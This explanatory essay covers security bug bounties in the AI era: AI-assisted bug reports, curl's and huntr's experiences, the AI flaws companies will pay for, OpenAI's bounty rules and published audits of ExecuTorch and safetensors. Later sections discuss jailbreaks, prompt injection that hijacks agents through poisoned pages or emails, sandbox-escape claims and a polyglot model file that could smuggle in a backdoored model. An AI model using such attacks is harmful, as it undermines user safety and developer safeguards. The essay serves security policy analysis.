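*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of AI in bug reports, covering 120,918 reports from 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. One language model labelled every report, a second repeated the work, and three people settled the disagreements. The reports come from public issue trackers, where most people describe faults they found while using the software. Presumably few of the faults were security flaws and few of the reporters expected payment, which gives bounty hunters more reason to exaggerate. The results therefore apply only loosely to bounties.

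The share of reports made with AI grew from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. These are minimum figures, because many people who use AI do not mention it. Usually a person had encountered the fault and AI helped with the report, but cases in which AI found the fault itself rose from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026.

AI made reports more complete but no more likely to be correct. About 51% of reports involving AI were highly complete, compared with 34% of the rest. When Liu and colleagues compared reports from the same project and quarter, though, maintainers confirmed the two kinds at almost the same rate. Among AI reports that received a verdict, the confirmed share rose by about five percentage points a quarter, but nearly half of all AI reports never received one.

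The odds that maintainers confirmed a report were 2.25 times as high when AI had helped to reproduce the fault, which would raise a 50% chance to 69%. They were 1.42 times as high when AI had helped with diagnosis, while help with writing made no detectable difference. These associations may not be causal, because people who reproduce a fault may simply be more careful.

Maintainers rejected eight of the 34 reproducers (test cases meant to trigger the fault) that were disclosed as AI-written, or 23.5%, compared with 5.1% of the others. This is weak evidence against the benefit of AI help with reproduction, because the sample is small and maintainers may be more likely to learn that a test came from AI when it fails and they ask about it.

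Liu and colleagues then sent in 53 reports of their own about faults that AI had found. They ran each test on the latest version, had a colleague check it for mistakes and answered the maintainers' questions. Maintainers confirmed 37 of the reports and rejected two. All 53 came from fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual inputs until something breaks, and faults of that kind are easier to prove than most. Even so, the team's checking saved the maintainers hours of work.

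### Five remedies and whom they exclude

The obvious remedy is to require a proof of concept. This moves part of C to the hunter and stops people from reporting flaws they have only imagined. But it also excludes hunters who cannot afford to build one, which for AI infrastructure could include anyone without a GPU cluster. For ordinary software, a proof of concept now takes less work because AI writes many of them.

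A demonstration shows what a program does, but not whether that behavior is a security flaw. In November 2026 an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a reproducer. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, the running page of Stenberg's blog, gives the team's first verdicts: five were security flaws, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one proposed a change that would have created the flaw it warned of. Requiring a proof of concept would have stopped few of the 40 reports that were not security flaws.

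A refundable deposit makes false reports expensive to send. If the programme keeps a deposit D whenever a report fails, it breaks even when qV + (1 − q)D = C. With the earlier values and a valid share of 5%, D is about $105. A sender whose reports are valid 5% of the time would forfeit an average of $100 per report, while one who is right 60% of the time would forfeit $42. A hunter with little money, or no easy way to send it abroad, might not report at all. curl's readers often suggested an entrance fee, but Stenberg turned it down because it would keep out such hunters and because international payments and refunds would create more work. The payer also keeps $105 for each report it rejects, so hunters who already distrust its verdicts may trust them even less.

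A reputation threshold costs nobody money but, like an invitation-only programme, it shuts out newcomers and the variety they bring. Reputation is also an unreliable filter, as the WebSocket report showed. The threshold works best for deciding which reports to read first.

Submission limits mainly affect the most productive bug hunters. Engineers at Aisle, a security company with its own AI tools, found 35 curl vulnerabilities in about a year, more than anyone else ever has, and a strict limit would have restricted them. It would do much less to reduce reports from many occasional senders. In the data from Liu and colleagues, 1,385 accounts sent the 1,939 AI-involved reports of 2026, an average of 1.4 each.

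Programs that pay nothing for reports exclude people who need the income. curl could do without those people because it is famous, its code is public and anyone can test it on a laptop. Companies that sell AI security tools also gain publicity from finding flaws in it. An obscure training library has none of these advantages, and a bug hunter who would have to spend $1,000 on GPUs to test it is unlikely to do so just for the credit.

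curl has since tried something that only an open project can. From 26 October 2026 it has asked hunters to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that anyone can help to judge and fix them. Stenberg accepts that attackers get a slightly longer opportunity. A company with private code would have to disclose that code to get the same help.

Developers can also lower C, the cost of a check, by using AI in triage. If that halved C to $150, the threshold in the example would fall from 7.5% to 3.75%.

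### When the payer gets it wrong

The value of q depends on what the payer counts as a flaw, as well as on hunters' honesty and skill. In the autumn of 2026 curl's maintainers began to demand more before calling something a low-severity flaw, because AI tools kept finding odd combinations of options that no real user would choose. Stenberg notes that this stricter standard partly explains why only 11% of the scanner's claims passed. At a programme that pays, a stricter standard would also save money, so hunters would have reason to question the motive.

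Wrong rejections can drive good hunters away. The hunter in the earlier example, who had a 60% chance of acceptance, made $5 per search. If the programme wrongly rejected a fifth of the reports it should accept, that chance would fall to 48%, and the hunter would lose $16 per search. Wrongly lowering a report's severity has the same effect if it cuts the reward by a fifth.

Many disputes have no clear answer. In March 2022 a hunter showed that a malicious server could make curl's library loop indefinitely by closing a connection in the middle of a message. The hunter called this a denial-of-service flaw, one that lets an attacker stop a program from doing its job. Stenberg replied that a server can always stall a transfer, so an application without a time limit is already exposed, and ruled that it was only a bug. The hunter disagreed. curl fixed the bug anyway, so the project benefited from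 the report without paying a reward.

Bounty hunters can appeal some refusals, but usually not decisions about payment. In February 2026, someone whose report curl had dismissed asked MITRE, which oversees the CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities, to list the issue. An entry publicly credits the finder but doesn't oblige anyone to pay. Stenberg was sure his team had decided correctly, but his account gives only his side.

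One protection against unfair rejections is to have one party judge reports and another pay the rewards. Under curl's arrangement with the Internet Bug Bounty, the maintainers alone decided whether a report was valid and the fund paid the reward, so the maintainers saved no reward money by rejecting a report. Another protection is to publish rejected reports, as curl does, so that hunters can see how it has ruled on similar cases before they spend weeks on a search. An AI developer could publish summaries of its rulings on private systems, though outsiders would have to trust its account of the facts in each case.

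## Bounties for open-source machine learning code

Curl's maintainers chose to join a bounty program in which an outside fund paid the rewards. For many open-source AI projects, a company offered money for flaws in the code without giving the maintainers a choice, and the maintainers, who were often volunteers, received the reports.

When a company pays bounties for flaws in someone else's project, the costs in the break-even rule are split between the company and the project's maintainers. Suppose the company pays $1,000 for each valid report. If the valid share falls from 15% to 5%, as in the earlier example, the maintainers' checking cost per real flaw rises from $2,000 to $6,000, but the company still pays $1,000. The company therefore has little financial reason to filter out false reports, and the maintainers still have to repair the flaw.

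Huntr, which paid for flaws in other people's open-source AI code until June 2026, is the clearest example.

### From report to payment

A hunter sent a private report through huntr's website, and huntr invited the project's maintainer to confirm or reject it. If the maintainer did not reply, huntr's staff decided within 45 days, according to huntr's *Participation Guidelines*. Huntr paid the hunter for a confirmed flaw and usually gave the flaw a CVE number. It then encouraged the maintainer to write a fix and paid for the fix too. Ninety days after the report arrived, huntr queued it for publication, though maintainers could ask for more time.

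Under Huntr's *Terms of Service*, the hunter earned the bounty when the flaw was confirmed, whether or not anyone fixed it. Maintainers earned nothing for checking reports, but whoever wrote an accepted fix usually got an extra 25% of the bounty. On a $1,000 bounty, that is $250, enough to pay for three hours and 20 minutes of work at $75 an hour.

The terms also barred hunters from contacting a project directly, and those who did would lose the bounty. This could be awkward for projects that had never used huntr. A GitHub user called Fewword once posted a public notice on an AI project's page, telling the maintainers that huntr held several serious reports about their code. Fewword said they should fix the flaws "ASAP" and that one way to read the reports was to sign up to huntr.

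Huntr tried to limit the burden. It asked for a proof of concept that worked in realistic conditions, and its staff normally classed some findings as merely informative, such as a library opening pickle files only on the user's own machine. Under this rule, a flaw like the one in Accelerate would probably have earned nothing.

### What the owners gained

Adam Nygate, founder of 418Sec, started huntr in 2020 for open-source software of every kind. By 2022 huntr had become the world's fifth-largest issuer of CVE numbers and had more than ten thousand researchers, according to Protect AI, the AI security company that bought it in August 2023.

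Protect AI limited the programme to AI software. Huntr (2023) told hunters it might multiply a bounty by up to ten if the flaw let an attacker read or change a model or its training data. The findings went into Sightline, a vulnerability database that Protect AI launched in 2024. Paying customers could read about fixed flaws an average of 30 days before the public, according to Protect AI's *Detect, assess, and remediate vulnerabilities in your AI supply chain*. When that page was written, customers could see 56 flaws that were not yet public. Protect AI also acquired the rights to hunters' reports.

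The same page lists total earnings of over $500,000, shared among more than 15,000 researchers and maintainers. The average is about $33 each, so most probably earned very little.

Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025. It planned to make Protect AI's technology and staff central to Prisma AIRS, its AI security product, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Palo Alto Networks Completes Acquisition of Protect AI*. In June 2026, the Sightline website still advertised early access to findings from huntr's hunters.

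Protect AI, and later Palo Alto Networks, could earn money from each confirmed flaw by selling early warnings, while the maintainer who had checked the flaw got a share only by writing the repair. Selling early warnings is not necessarily harmful, since maintainers often want some time between a repair and its publication.

### What maintainers thought

For *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024), Ayala, Ngo and Garcia asked 51 maintainers to list the benefits and problems of reviewing reports, had 90 rate those benefits and problems, and interviewed 17. Of the 90, 62 had no security background and 60 worked on projects without sponsorship or public funding.

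Maintainers' biggest problem was hunters who cared more about money or CVE credits than about the software's security, followed by pressure to review reports quickly. Poor communication came last. By the scoring formula that Akgul and colleagues used for hunters, a maintainer would rate hunters' priorities as a bigger problem than poor communication 79% of the time. Hunters ranked slow or missing replies as their own biggest problem, so they may feel neglected when a volunteer is working at a normal pace.

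Eleven of the 17 interviewees had received reports that exaggerated a flaw's severity. One worried that a hunter who got no immediate reply might publish the flaw or exploit it. Another struggled so much with a repair that they removed the affected feature.

Still, most maintainers thought the reports had made their software safer, and all 17 interviewees wanted to make time for real flaws. The sample probably leans towards people with good experiences, because everyone in the first survey and the interviews had confirmed at least one flaw through huntr. This excluded maintainers who ignored the platform or received only junk reports. Most of the projects also dated from before huntr's move to AI.

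### How many flaws were fixed?

For their preliminary study, Ayala and Garcia collected 6,427 huntr reports on AI and other software. They compared the severity of the AI flaws with that of all flaws in the NVD in 2022.

| Severity | AI flaws on huntr | All flaws in the NVD, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.1% | 14.7% |
| Medium | 25.7% | 60.7% |
| High | 48.6% | 24.6%, including critical |
| Critical | 23.6% | Included in high |

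About 72% of the AI flaws were high or critical, nearly three times the share in the National Vulnerability Database. A bounty gives hunters a reason to look for severe flaws and to rate their finds highly, so this difference does not show that AI software is three times as dangerous.

Path traversal, in which an attacker uses a doctored file name to reach files outside the permitted folder, was the most common kind of AI flaw, at 11.3%. Faulty access controls came next, then denial of service. All three are familiar problems in web software, as one would expect if bounty hunters start with the easiest searches.

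Reviewing a report of an AI flaw took 85.7 days on average. Developers had fixed 50.5% of the AI flaws, compared with 99.7% of the others. Ayala and Garcia take the gap as a sign that AI flaws are harder to repair.

However, the AI reports date from September 2023 to February 2025 and the others from September 2021 to September 2023, and huntr seems to have changed its publication practice in between. In its 2023 announcement, huntr still listed it as a goal to publish reports when a maintainer did not respond. Before then, many ignored reports probably stayed private, and the study includes only published ones.

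Suppose maintainers fix 50 out of every 100 flaws in both periods. If huntr publishes only the fixed flaws in the first period, the fix rate among published flaws is 100%. If it publishes all flaws after 90 days in the second period, that rate drops to 50%, even though maintainers are fixing the same share. Nobody can tell how much of the real gap arose this way without seeing the unpublished reports.

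The 50.5% figure is itself uncertain. Huntr's staff could confirm a flaw when the maintainer didn't respond, and some maintainers may have thought there was nothing to fix. The average review time is close to the 90-day publication date, so it may partly reflect huntr's timetable. The researchers took at most the 100 latest reports from each project, so older reports are missing for projects with more than 100.

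A repaired flaw is still dangerous to users who don't know they need to update. Of the AI flaws with CVE numbers, 44.4% were missing from the National Vulnerability Database, which many automatic warning systems rely on. Ayala and Garcia blame this partly on a backlog at the agency that runs the database.

### Apache refuses and huntr stops

The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports hundreds of open-source projects, never made huntr part of its official reporting process, but it occasionally looked at huntr reports as a courtesy. It stopped accepting them after "the volume exploded and the quality imploded", according to the foundation's *huntr.com discontinued*.

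By then, most reports to Apache from any source involved a language model, but those from huntr seemed especially careless. Huntr also gave Apache no good way to manage reports automatically. Apache says it told huntr about the problems and got no response. Hunters can still report through Apache's official channel, but it pays no bounty, and under huntr's terms they would have lost huntr's bounty by reporting there.

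Huntr stopped taking new reports on open-source code on 30 June 2026. It said a major reason was to "relieve OSS [open-source software] maintainers of the heavy burden of triaging vulnerability reports". Apache's experience makes that believable. Huntr may also have had a commercial reason, since it switched to contests on simulated AI agents, which fit well with a product that protects such agents.

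The company promised to process as many waiting reports as it could before locking the system on 31 July. It would keep the rest private and pay nothing for them, so hunters with valid reports near the back of the queue lost their reward. Huntr advised maintainers to save their data because it guaranteed access only until 30 August. If a maintainer missed that notice, a real flaw could have stayed in the code after they lost access to the report describing it.

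Huntr kept one programme open, for flaws in the file formats that store AI models. It planned to turn the programme into a contest eventually, but promised plenty of notice and said it would first process every pending report.

### Would different payments have helped?

Ayala and colleagues found that extra financial incentives, including rewards for fixes, were third on maintainers' list of wanted features, just behind help from security experts and better reputation scores for hunters. Huntr already paid for repairs, but the payment was small compared with the work. If 15% of reports were valid, the bounty would have to reach $8,000 before the 25% repair payment covered the $2,000 spent on checking, let alone the repair.

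The Internet Bug Bounty, which funded curl's rewards, also spent most of its money on discovery. It has paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80% for finding flaws and 20% for fixing them, according to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026). Fixes therefore received roughly $300,000 over 14 years.

Larger payments for repairs could bring many bad patches on top of the bad reports. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) reports that researchers at the password company 1Password tested AI-written patches in 2026 and found that 49.3% left at least one way to exploit the flaw. Another 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed how the program behaved. A maintainer has to catch these mistakes, so someone still has to pay for the checking as well as the repairs.

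Paying maintainers for the time they spend on triage covers that cost directly. In March 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others pledged $12.5 million to two Linux Foundation security initiatives, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026). If all of it went to checking reports, it would pay for about 42,000 at $300 each, which is a lot for one project but not for all open-source software. In a statement quoted in CNews' *ИТ-гиганты сбросились на борьбу с потоком бесполезных багрепортов, написанных ИИ* (2026), Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman warned that grants alone would not solve the problem.

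A grant also gives the sender no reason to send fewer false reports. A company that offers bounties on other people's code could instead pay the maintainers $300 for every report it forwards, true or false. If 5% of the reports were valid, it would spend $6,000 on checking fees per real flaw, and filtering out false reports would soon be worth the expense. The payments would need a cap, or a project could make money by attracting false reports.

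The filtering can work. In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft produced thousands of raw AI findings, then checked them and cut them to 99 before sending them as private reports to the maintainers of six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

The third option is to pay hunters only after a fix, which would encourage them to write clear reports and help with the patch. But it would also penalise them for a maintainer's delay. The hunter in the earlier example averaged $105 in rewards per search, against costs of $100. If maintainers fixed only half of the confirmed flaws, the average would fall to $52.50, and the reward would have to rise from $5,000 to over $9,500 for the hunter to break even. Hunters would favour projects with paid staff, avoid neglected ones, and have even more reason to pester volunteers.

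Paying for each check seems the best of these options because the company that attracts false reports bears their cost. A modest bonus after the fix could reward hunters who help, without making their whole income depend on someone else's free time.

### What still pays in December 2026

The large programmes that paid for flaws in open-source code have all cut back.

| Programme | Stopped in 2026 | Still open |
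|---|---|---|
| Huntr | Reports on open-source AI code | Flaws in model file formats, according to its notice of June 2026 |
| Internet Bug Bounty | New submissions, paused in the spring | None announced with the pause |
| Google's open-source programme | Product flaws, from 1 October | Supply-chain reports, about ways to tamper with how software is built or delivered |

HackerOne, which runs the Internet Bug Bounty, said the pause was because AI had made discoveries grow faster than projects' capacity to fix the flaws, according to Slashdot (2026). Google also directs bug hunters to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements rather than reports. Google may also accept some open-source flaws through its cloud programme.

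*FLARE-AI* (2026) describes the bounties that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have for their own AI systems, but these are not a general substitute for a programme that covers community-run libraries. Someone who finds an ordinary flaw in such a library may well have to report it without pay. Huntr suggested that maintainers move to GitHub Security Advisories, a private reporting tool that offers no reward.

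## Which AI flaws developers agree to pay for

The large AI companies still run bounties on their own products, and in November 2026 OpenAI made one of its bounties much more generous. But companies pay only for the kinds of flaws they put in scope, and they leave out many of the flaws people find in chatbots and agents.

A programme's scope affects v, the term in the hunter's formula for the chance that the programme accepts a report. If the rules exclude a flaw, v is zero, so the hunter in the earlier example loses the whole $100 cost of the search, whatever the reward. When the rules don't mention a kind of flaw, the hunter has to guess v. With the other values unchanged, the search breaks even when v is about 57%, so a hunter who estimates it at 50% should expect to lose money.

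### Why a model's behaviour is hard to price

If a server lets one customer read another's files, a reviewer can repeat the attack, a programmer can add the missing check, and nobody disputes that the files should be private. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, is much harder to judge.

Models usually generate text partly at random, so a jailbreak that worked for the hunter may fail for the reviewer. If it works 10% of the time, a reviewer who tries it five times has a 59% chance of never seeing it work.

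There may also be no way to fix the flaw. The developer can block one wording of a prompt or retrain the model, but a slightly different wording may still get through. OpenAI excludes model safety problems from its security bounty because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

Duplicate jailbreaks are harder to recognise than duplicate reports of a bug in code. Two hunters who find the same missing check will point to the same line, but two jailbreaks with different wording might exploit one weakness or two. A programme that paid $500 for every new wording could spend $50,000 on a hundred jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness, without fixing it.

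People also disagree about what counts as harm. OpenAI won't pay for a jailbreak that makes a model use rude language or give out information that a search engine would easily find.

All this lowers V, the value of a valid report to the programme. If V drops from $4,000 to $1,000 because the developer can do little with a report, and checking each report still costs $300, then 30% of reports must be valid for the programme to break even, up from 7.5%.

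### What 264 companies accepted

Piao and colleagues looked at how AI companies handled these problems in rules published up to August 2025. They took their 264 companies from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm. About 40% ran a bounty, 16% had a disclosure programme without rewards, and 8% gave only a contact address. The other 96 companies (36%) had no reporting channel.

Of the 264, 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that sell models, 48% did. Among makers of data science and machine learning platforms, the group closest to AI infrastructure, 68% had no channel for any kind of report. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot.

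They sorted the companies into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 companies, 17%).** These tell hunters what to do with AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, explain in some detail what they want. Another 29 simply add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight, which then included OpenAI, direct AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing.
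- **Silent (115 companies, 44%).** These accept reports but have not updated their rules for AI.
- **Restrictive (103 companies, 39%).** Seven of these refuse AI reports, and the other 96 are the companies with no channel.

"Restrictive" is a harsh name for the last group, since 93% of its members have not refused anything in particular. Companies may also fix flaws that their policies don't mention. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, did this with prompt injection flaws. The boundaries between the profiles are also a little uncertain, because the 46 proactive companies and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53, while only 48 companies supposedly mention AI.

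Each acceptance rate in the study is a share of the times a policy took a position on that kind of flaw, so it leaves out companies that said nothing about it.

| Kind of flaw | Times mentioned | Times in scope | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a private model) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting training data) | 7 | 6 | 86% |
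| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The 71% for prompt injection therefore means ten acceptances in 14 mentions. Those ten are less than 4% of all 264 companies. The study's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, apparently because someone divided the one acceptance by the six exclusions instead of all seven mentions.

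Companies nearly always accept reports of flaws that let an attacker take something, such as data or a model, but are much less willing to accept complaints about what a model says. Some policies explicitly require a flaw to have a particular consequence. For example, one accepts certain AI flaws only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data.

When companies explained an exclusion, eight said that the flaw had no demonstrable impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, five that they could not reproduce such flaws, and four that the risk was low. Only two said that they could not patch them, although the lack of a repair may be the deepest problem with paying for jailbreaks.

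Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. It does accept reports of model extraction, because a model's design and weights are valuable intellectual property. It has a separate reward programme for abuse, and publishes how it assesses a report's impact and probability. Anthropic invites reports of any safety concern about its Claude models. According to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, it has also offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak in a separate campaign.

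When bounties cover AI flaws, companies usually price them like any others. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with public prices for AI flaws. Twenty used their ordinary price list, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the worst conventional flaw.

### OpenAI's two programmes

OpenAI's safety bounty now pays for some flaws that its security bounty excludes, a change from the unpaid channel that Piao and colleagues recorded.

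| | Security bounty | Safety bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Typical flaws in scope | Reading other users' messages, taking over an account | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information about a model's reasoning, ways around account bans |
| Out of scope | Jailbreaks, hallucinations, code that runs inside the sandbox | Jailbreaks, requests for general product improvements |
| Top reward | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | $7,500 at launch |

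ChatGPT can run Python code in a sealed environment called the sandbox. Hunters sometimes run code there and think they have broken into OpenAI's servers. OpenAI therefore requires anyone who claims to have escaped the sandbox to include the output of a command that identifies the operating system. It also shows what that output looks like inside the sandbox, so hunters can spot the mistake in seconds, before a reviewer has to.

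The safety bounty is broader, but a report still has to describe something OpenAI can fix. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes the company as wanting to reward bug fixes. For harms that are not on its list, OpenAI decides case by case, looking for a direct path to user harm and specific steps that would remove it. Most jailbreaks cannot meet that standard, but a hijacked agent can if, for example, OpenAI could make the agent ask permission before it sends an email.

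According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top safety reward goes to severe, consistently reproducible flaws reported with recommended fixes. It is less than a thirteenth of the top security reward before bonuses. Typical payments seem to have been closer. Quinn found that the first two safety rewards averaged $500, while security rewards had averaged $590.95 over the previous three months. Two rewards are too few to compare reliably, but the security average shows that hunters rarely earn close to the top reward.

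### Attacks that must work half the time

OpenAI's rule that a prompt injection must work at least half the time reduces the work of checking reports. A reviewer needs two attempts on average to reproduce an attack that works half the time, compared with 20 for one that works 5% of the time.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts. If a reviewer made ten and required five successes, an attack that works 70% of the time would pass 95% of the time, and one that works 30% of the time would pass 15% of the time. But an attack that works exactly half the time, and so should qualify, would fail the test 38% of the time. A hunter with a borderline attack would therefore benefit from making it more reliable before sending the report.

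A bigger weakness of the rule is that success rate is a poor measure of harm. The rule disqualifies a report of an attack that works 5% of the time, even though the attack could hijack 500 agents if 10,000 of them read the same poisoned web page. It accepts a report of one that works 60% of the time but needs a message written for one victim.

OpenAI could accept lower success rates for attacks that reach many people, though checking them would take longer. If an attack works 5% of the time, a reviewer would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Repeating the attack by hand would be tedious, but bounty hunters could supply a script that does it automatically.

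### From $100,000 to $171,925

OpenAI announced its new security rewards on 2 November 2026. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. OpenAI now pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT. It still pays up to $100,000 for exceptional flaws, but bonuses can increase the total.

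OpenAI's largest example starts with that $100,000 and applies three multipliers:

1. A high-quality report multiplies the reward by 1.15, which makes $115,000.
2. The top level of a five-tier loyalty scheme multiplies it by 1.15 again, which makes $132,250.
3. A bonus for flaws in a recent feature multiplies it by 1.30, which makes $171,925.

Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives the total and the multipliers for report quality and recent features. From these, the loyalty multiplier works out to 171,925 / (100,000 × 1.15 × 1.30) = 1.15.

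A second example supports that figure. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that the reward for taking over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. A base of $30,000 with the same three multipliers comes to $51,577.50. Both sums are illustrations, and OpenAI had not paid anyone the larger one when it made the announcement.

The quality bonus matters mostly for severe flaws. It adds $4,500 to a $30,000 reward, enough to pay a hunter for 60 hours of work on a careful demonstration at $75 an hour. It adds only $75, or one hour's pay, to a $500 reward.

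The loyalty bonus gives experienced hunters a reason to stay, but they have much stronger reasons to leave. If the chance of finding a flaw falls by more than 13%, a hunter at the top level would earn more from a new programme with the same base rewards and no bonus. The recent-feature bonus is twice as large and better targeted, because it encourages hunters to examine new code, much as Maillart and colleagues recommended.

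Severity still matters far more than any bonus. Punto Informatico reports that researchers at Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that let them read private chats. It also gives reading users' messages as an example of a flaw that could earn $100,000. The two cases may not be equally serious, but the 20-fold gap is much larger than the 1.72-fold effect of all three bonuses together. OpenAI can change a report's priority and reward at its sole discretion, though it promises a detailed explanation when it lowers them.

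The new ranges also apply to reports still waiting for a reward. If a bounty awarded in the previous 30 days would have been higher under the new ranges, OpenAI will pay the difference. Hunters therefore lose little or nothing by having reported promptly, and if they expect the same treatment next time, they have less reason to hold back a flaw in the hope of a higher bounty.

### Should jailbreaks earn bounties?

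An open bounty for jailbreaks would probably attract a huge number of reports, since anyone with an account can try to write a jailbreak. Many would describe the same weakness, which the developer might be unable to fix. Curl's maintainers struggled with the volume of reports even though they could settle most of them by reading the code.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should accept reports of a wider range of flaws from outsiders. It also calls for standard report forms, legal protection and a way to pass reports between companies. Sharing reports would help because many applications run on another company's model, so someone who finds a flaw in one may not know whom to tell.

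Few companies accept reports about some kinds of harm that often reach the public. Piao and colleagues linked about 320 recorded AI incidents to companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about them. The incident database relies heavily on news stories, which may exaggerate the share of misinformation and miss security flaws that companies fix quietly. Even so, Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track these harms, though they don't insist that companies pay for reports.

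That seems the right compromise. A company can learn from reports without promising a reward, and it can save its money for private campaigns to find the most dangerous jailbreaks, as OpenAI does for biological risks. But as with any unpaid programme, hunters who need the income will look elsewhere.

The case for every company offering legal protection is stronger, because a researcher who tests a model for dangerous answers can look like someone who wants to misuse it. Safe harbours appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of the others. In total, about 54 of the 264 companies, or one in five, offered one.

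OpenAI extends its safe harbour to research on model behaviour, even though it pays nothing for most of it. Researchers must use their own accounts, make no threats and keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI agrees to its release, which it aims to do within 90 days. Keeping a server flaw secret until it is patched makes sense, but secrecy is harder to defend when a weakness has no expected fix, because users might want to know about it.

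OpenAI can also make promises only for itself. Its agents connect to email, file storage and other services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. OpenAI requires anyone testing these connections to also obey the terms of the companies that run those services. A researcher who hijacks an agent through a test email account may have OpenAI's permission but still need the email provider's.

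## Fixed-budget audits

A security firm working under contract can ask for things a bounty hunter can't get, such as private source code or time with the engineers who wrote it. In a fixed-budget audit, the firm earns the same whatever it finds, so it can search code that probably has no flaws without losing pay, but it earns nothing extra for searching well.

### From the first call to the published report

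The security firm Trail of Bits audited ExecuTorch in early 2026. ExecuTorch is part of the PyTorch family of machine learning software and runs models on phones and other small devices. The audit report, *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* (Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren, 2026), gives dates for nearly every stage of the work.

The first stage of a fixed-budget audit is to agree on the scope. In one audit for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which arranges security reviews for open-source projects, the scope covered one version of the code and six main questions, such as whether a malicious model file could corrupt the memory of the device that opened it.

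Audit firms measure effort in person-weeks (one person working for one week). Three consultants spent nine person-weeks on ExecuTorch between 12 January and 11 February. They had all the source code and documentation, and they held four progress meetings with the client. Auditors can use such meetings to ask how the code is supposed to behave, which outside hunters often have to guess.

The code was too large to read in full, so the consultants looked for dangerous patterns, using both automated tools and reading by hand. They ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known kinds of mistake, with its public rules and their firm's private ones, and found nothing. They then wrote five new rules based on mistakes they had already seen in ExecuTorch, and found 26 more instances. Fuzzing with damaged model files contributed to 23 of the 42 findings in the report.

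Trail of Bits delivered a draft report on 17 February and went through it with the client. ExecuTorch's developers then had about ten weeks to make fixes. From 27 to 29 April, the consultants checked each fix but did not review the whole program again. The final report followed on 25 June, more than four months after the search for flaws had ended.

The client usually decides whether to publish an audit report. Trail of Bits marked the ExecuTorch report confidential and licensed it to OSTIF, which put it online. A client that dislikes its report can keep it private, so published audits are not a fair sample of all audits.

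### Safetensors and ExecuTorch

Safetensors is a file format for model weights, meant as a safer replacement for formats such as pickle. Trail of Bits reviewed its software library in March 2023 for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, together with Hugging Face and Stability AI. The review was a much smaller job than the ExecuTorch audit (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023, *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*).

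| | Safetensors, 2023 | ExecuTorch, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 2 person-weeks | 9 person-weeks |
| High severity | 0 | 8 |
| Medium | 3 | 14 |
| Low | 3 | 19 |
| Informational | 3 | 0 |
| Undetermined | 1 | 1 |
| Total findings | 10 | 42 |
| Resolved when the auditors checked | 9 | 37, and 3 more in part |

The main finding about safetensors was that the library accepted files with extra data at the end. Dahlgren and colleagues used this to build a file that was valid as both a safetensors model and a Keras model. An attacker could use such a file to make one program load a harmless model and another load a model with a hidden backdoor. Hugging Face changed the library to reject files with extra data.

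Some findings counted as "resolved" without the code becoming safe. For a conversion tool that could run an attacker's code, the fix was to add a warning and ask for confirmation. For two other findings, Hugging Face improved the documentation. It also made a change for the tenth finding, but had to undo it because the new version would have rejected legitimate models from PyTorch and other libraries.

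In ExecuTorch, 32 of the 42 findings concerned data the program did not check properly, often because of integer overflow. A computer stores a whole number in a fixed amount of space, and a sum that is too large wraps round to a small number. With 32-bit numbers, for example, 4,294,967,000 plus 1,000 comes out as 704. If a program adds a position to a size and makes sure the total is below a limit, an attacker can put huge numbers in a model file and still pass the check. The program may then write outside the memory meant for the model, which can let the attacker run code. Another high-severity flaw came from an inequality sign that pointed the wrong way.

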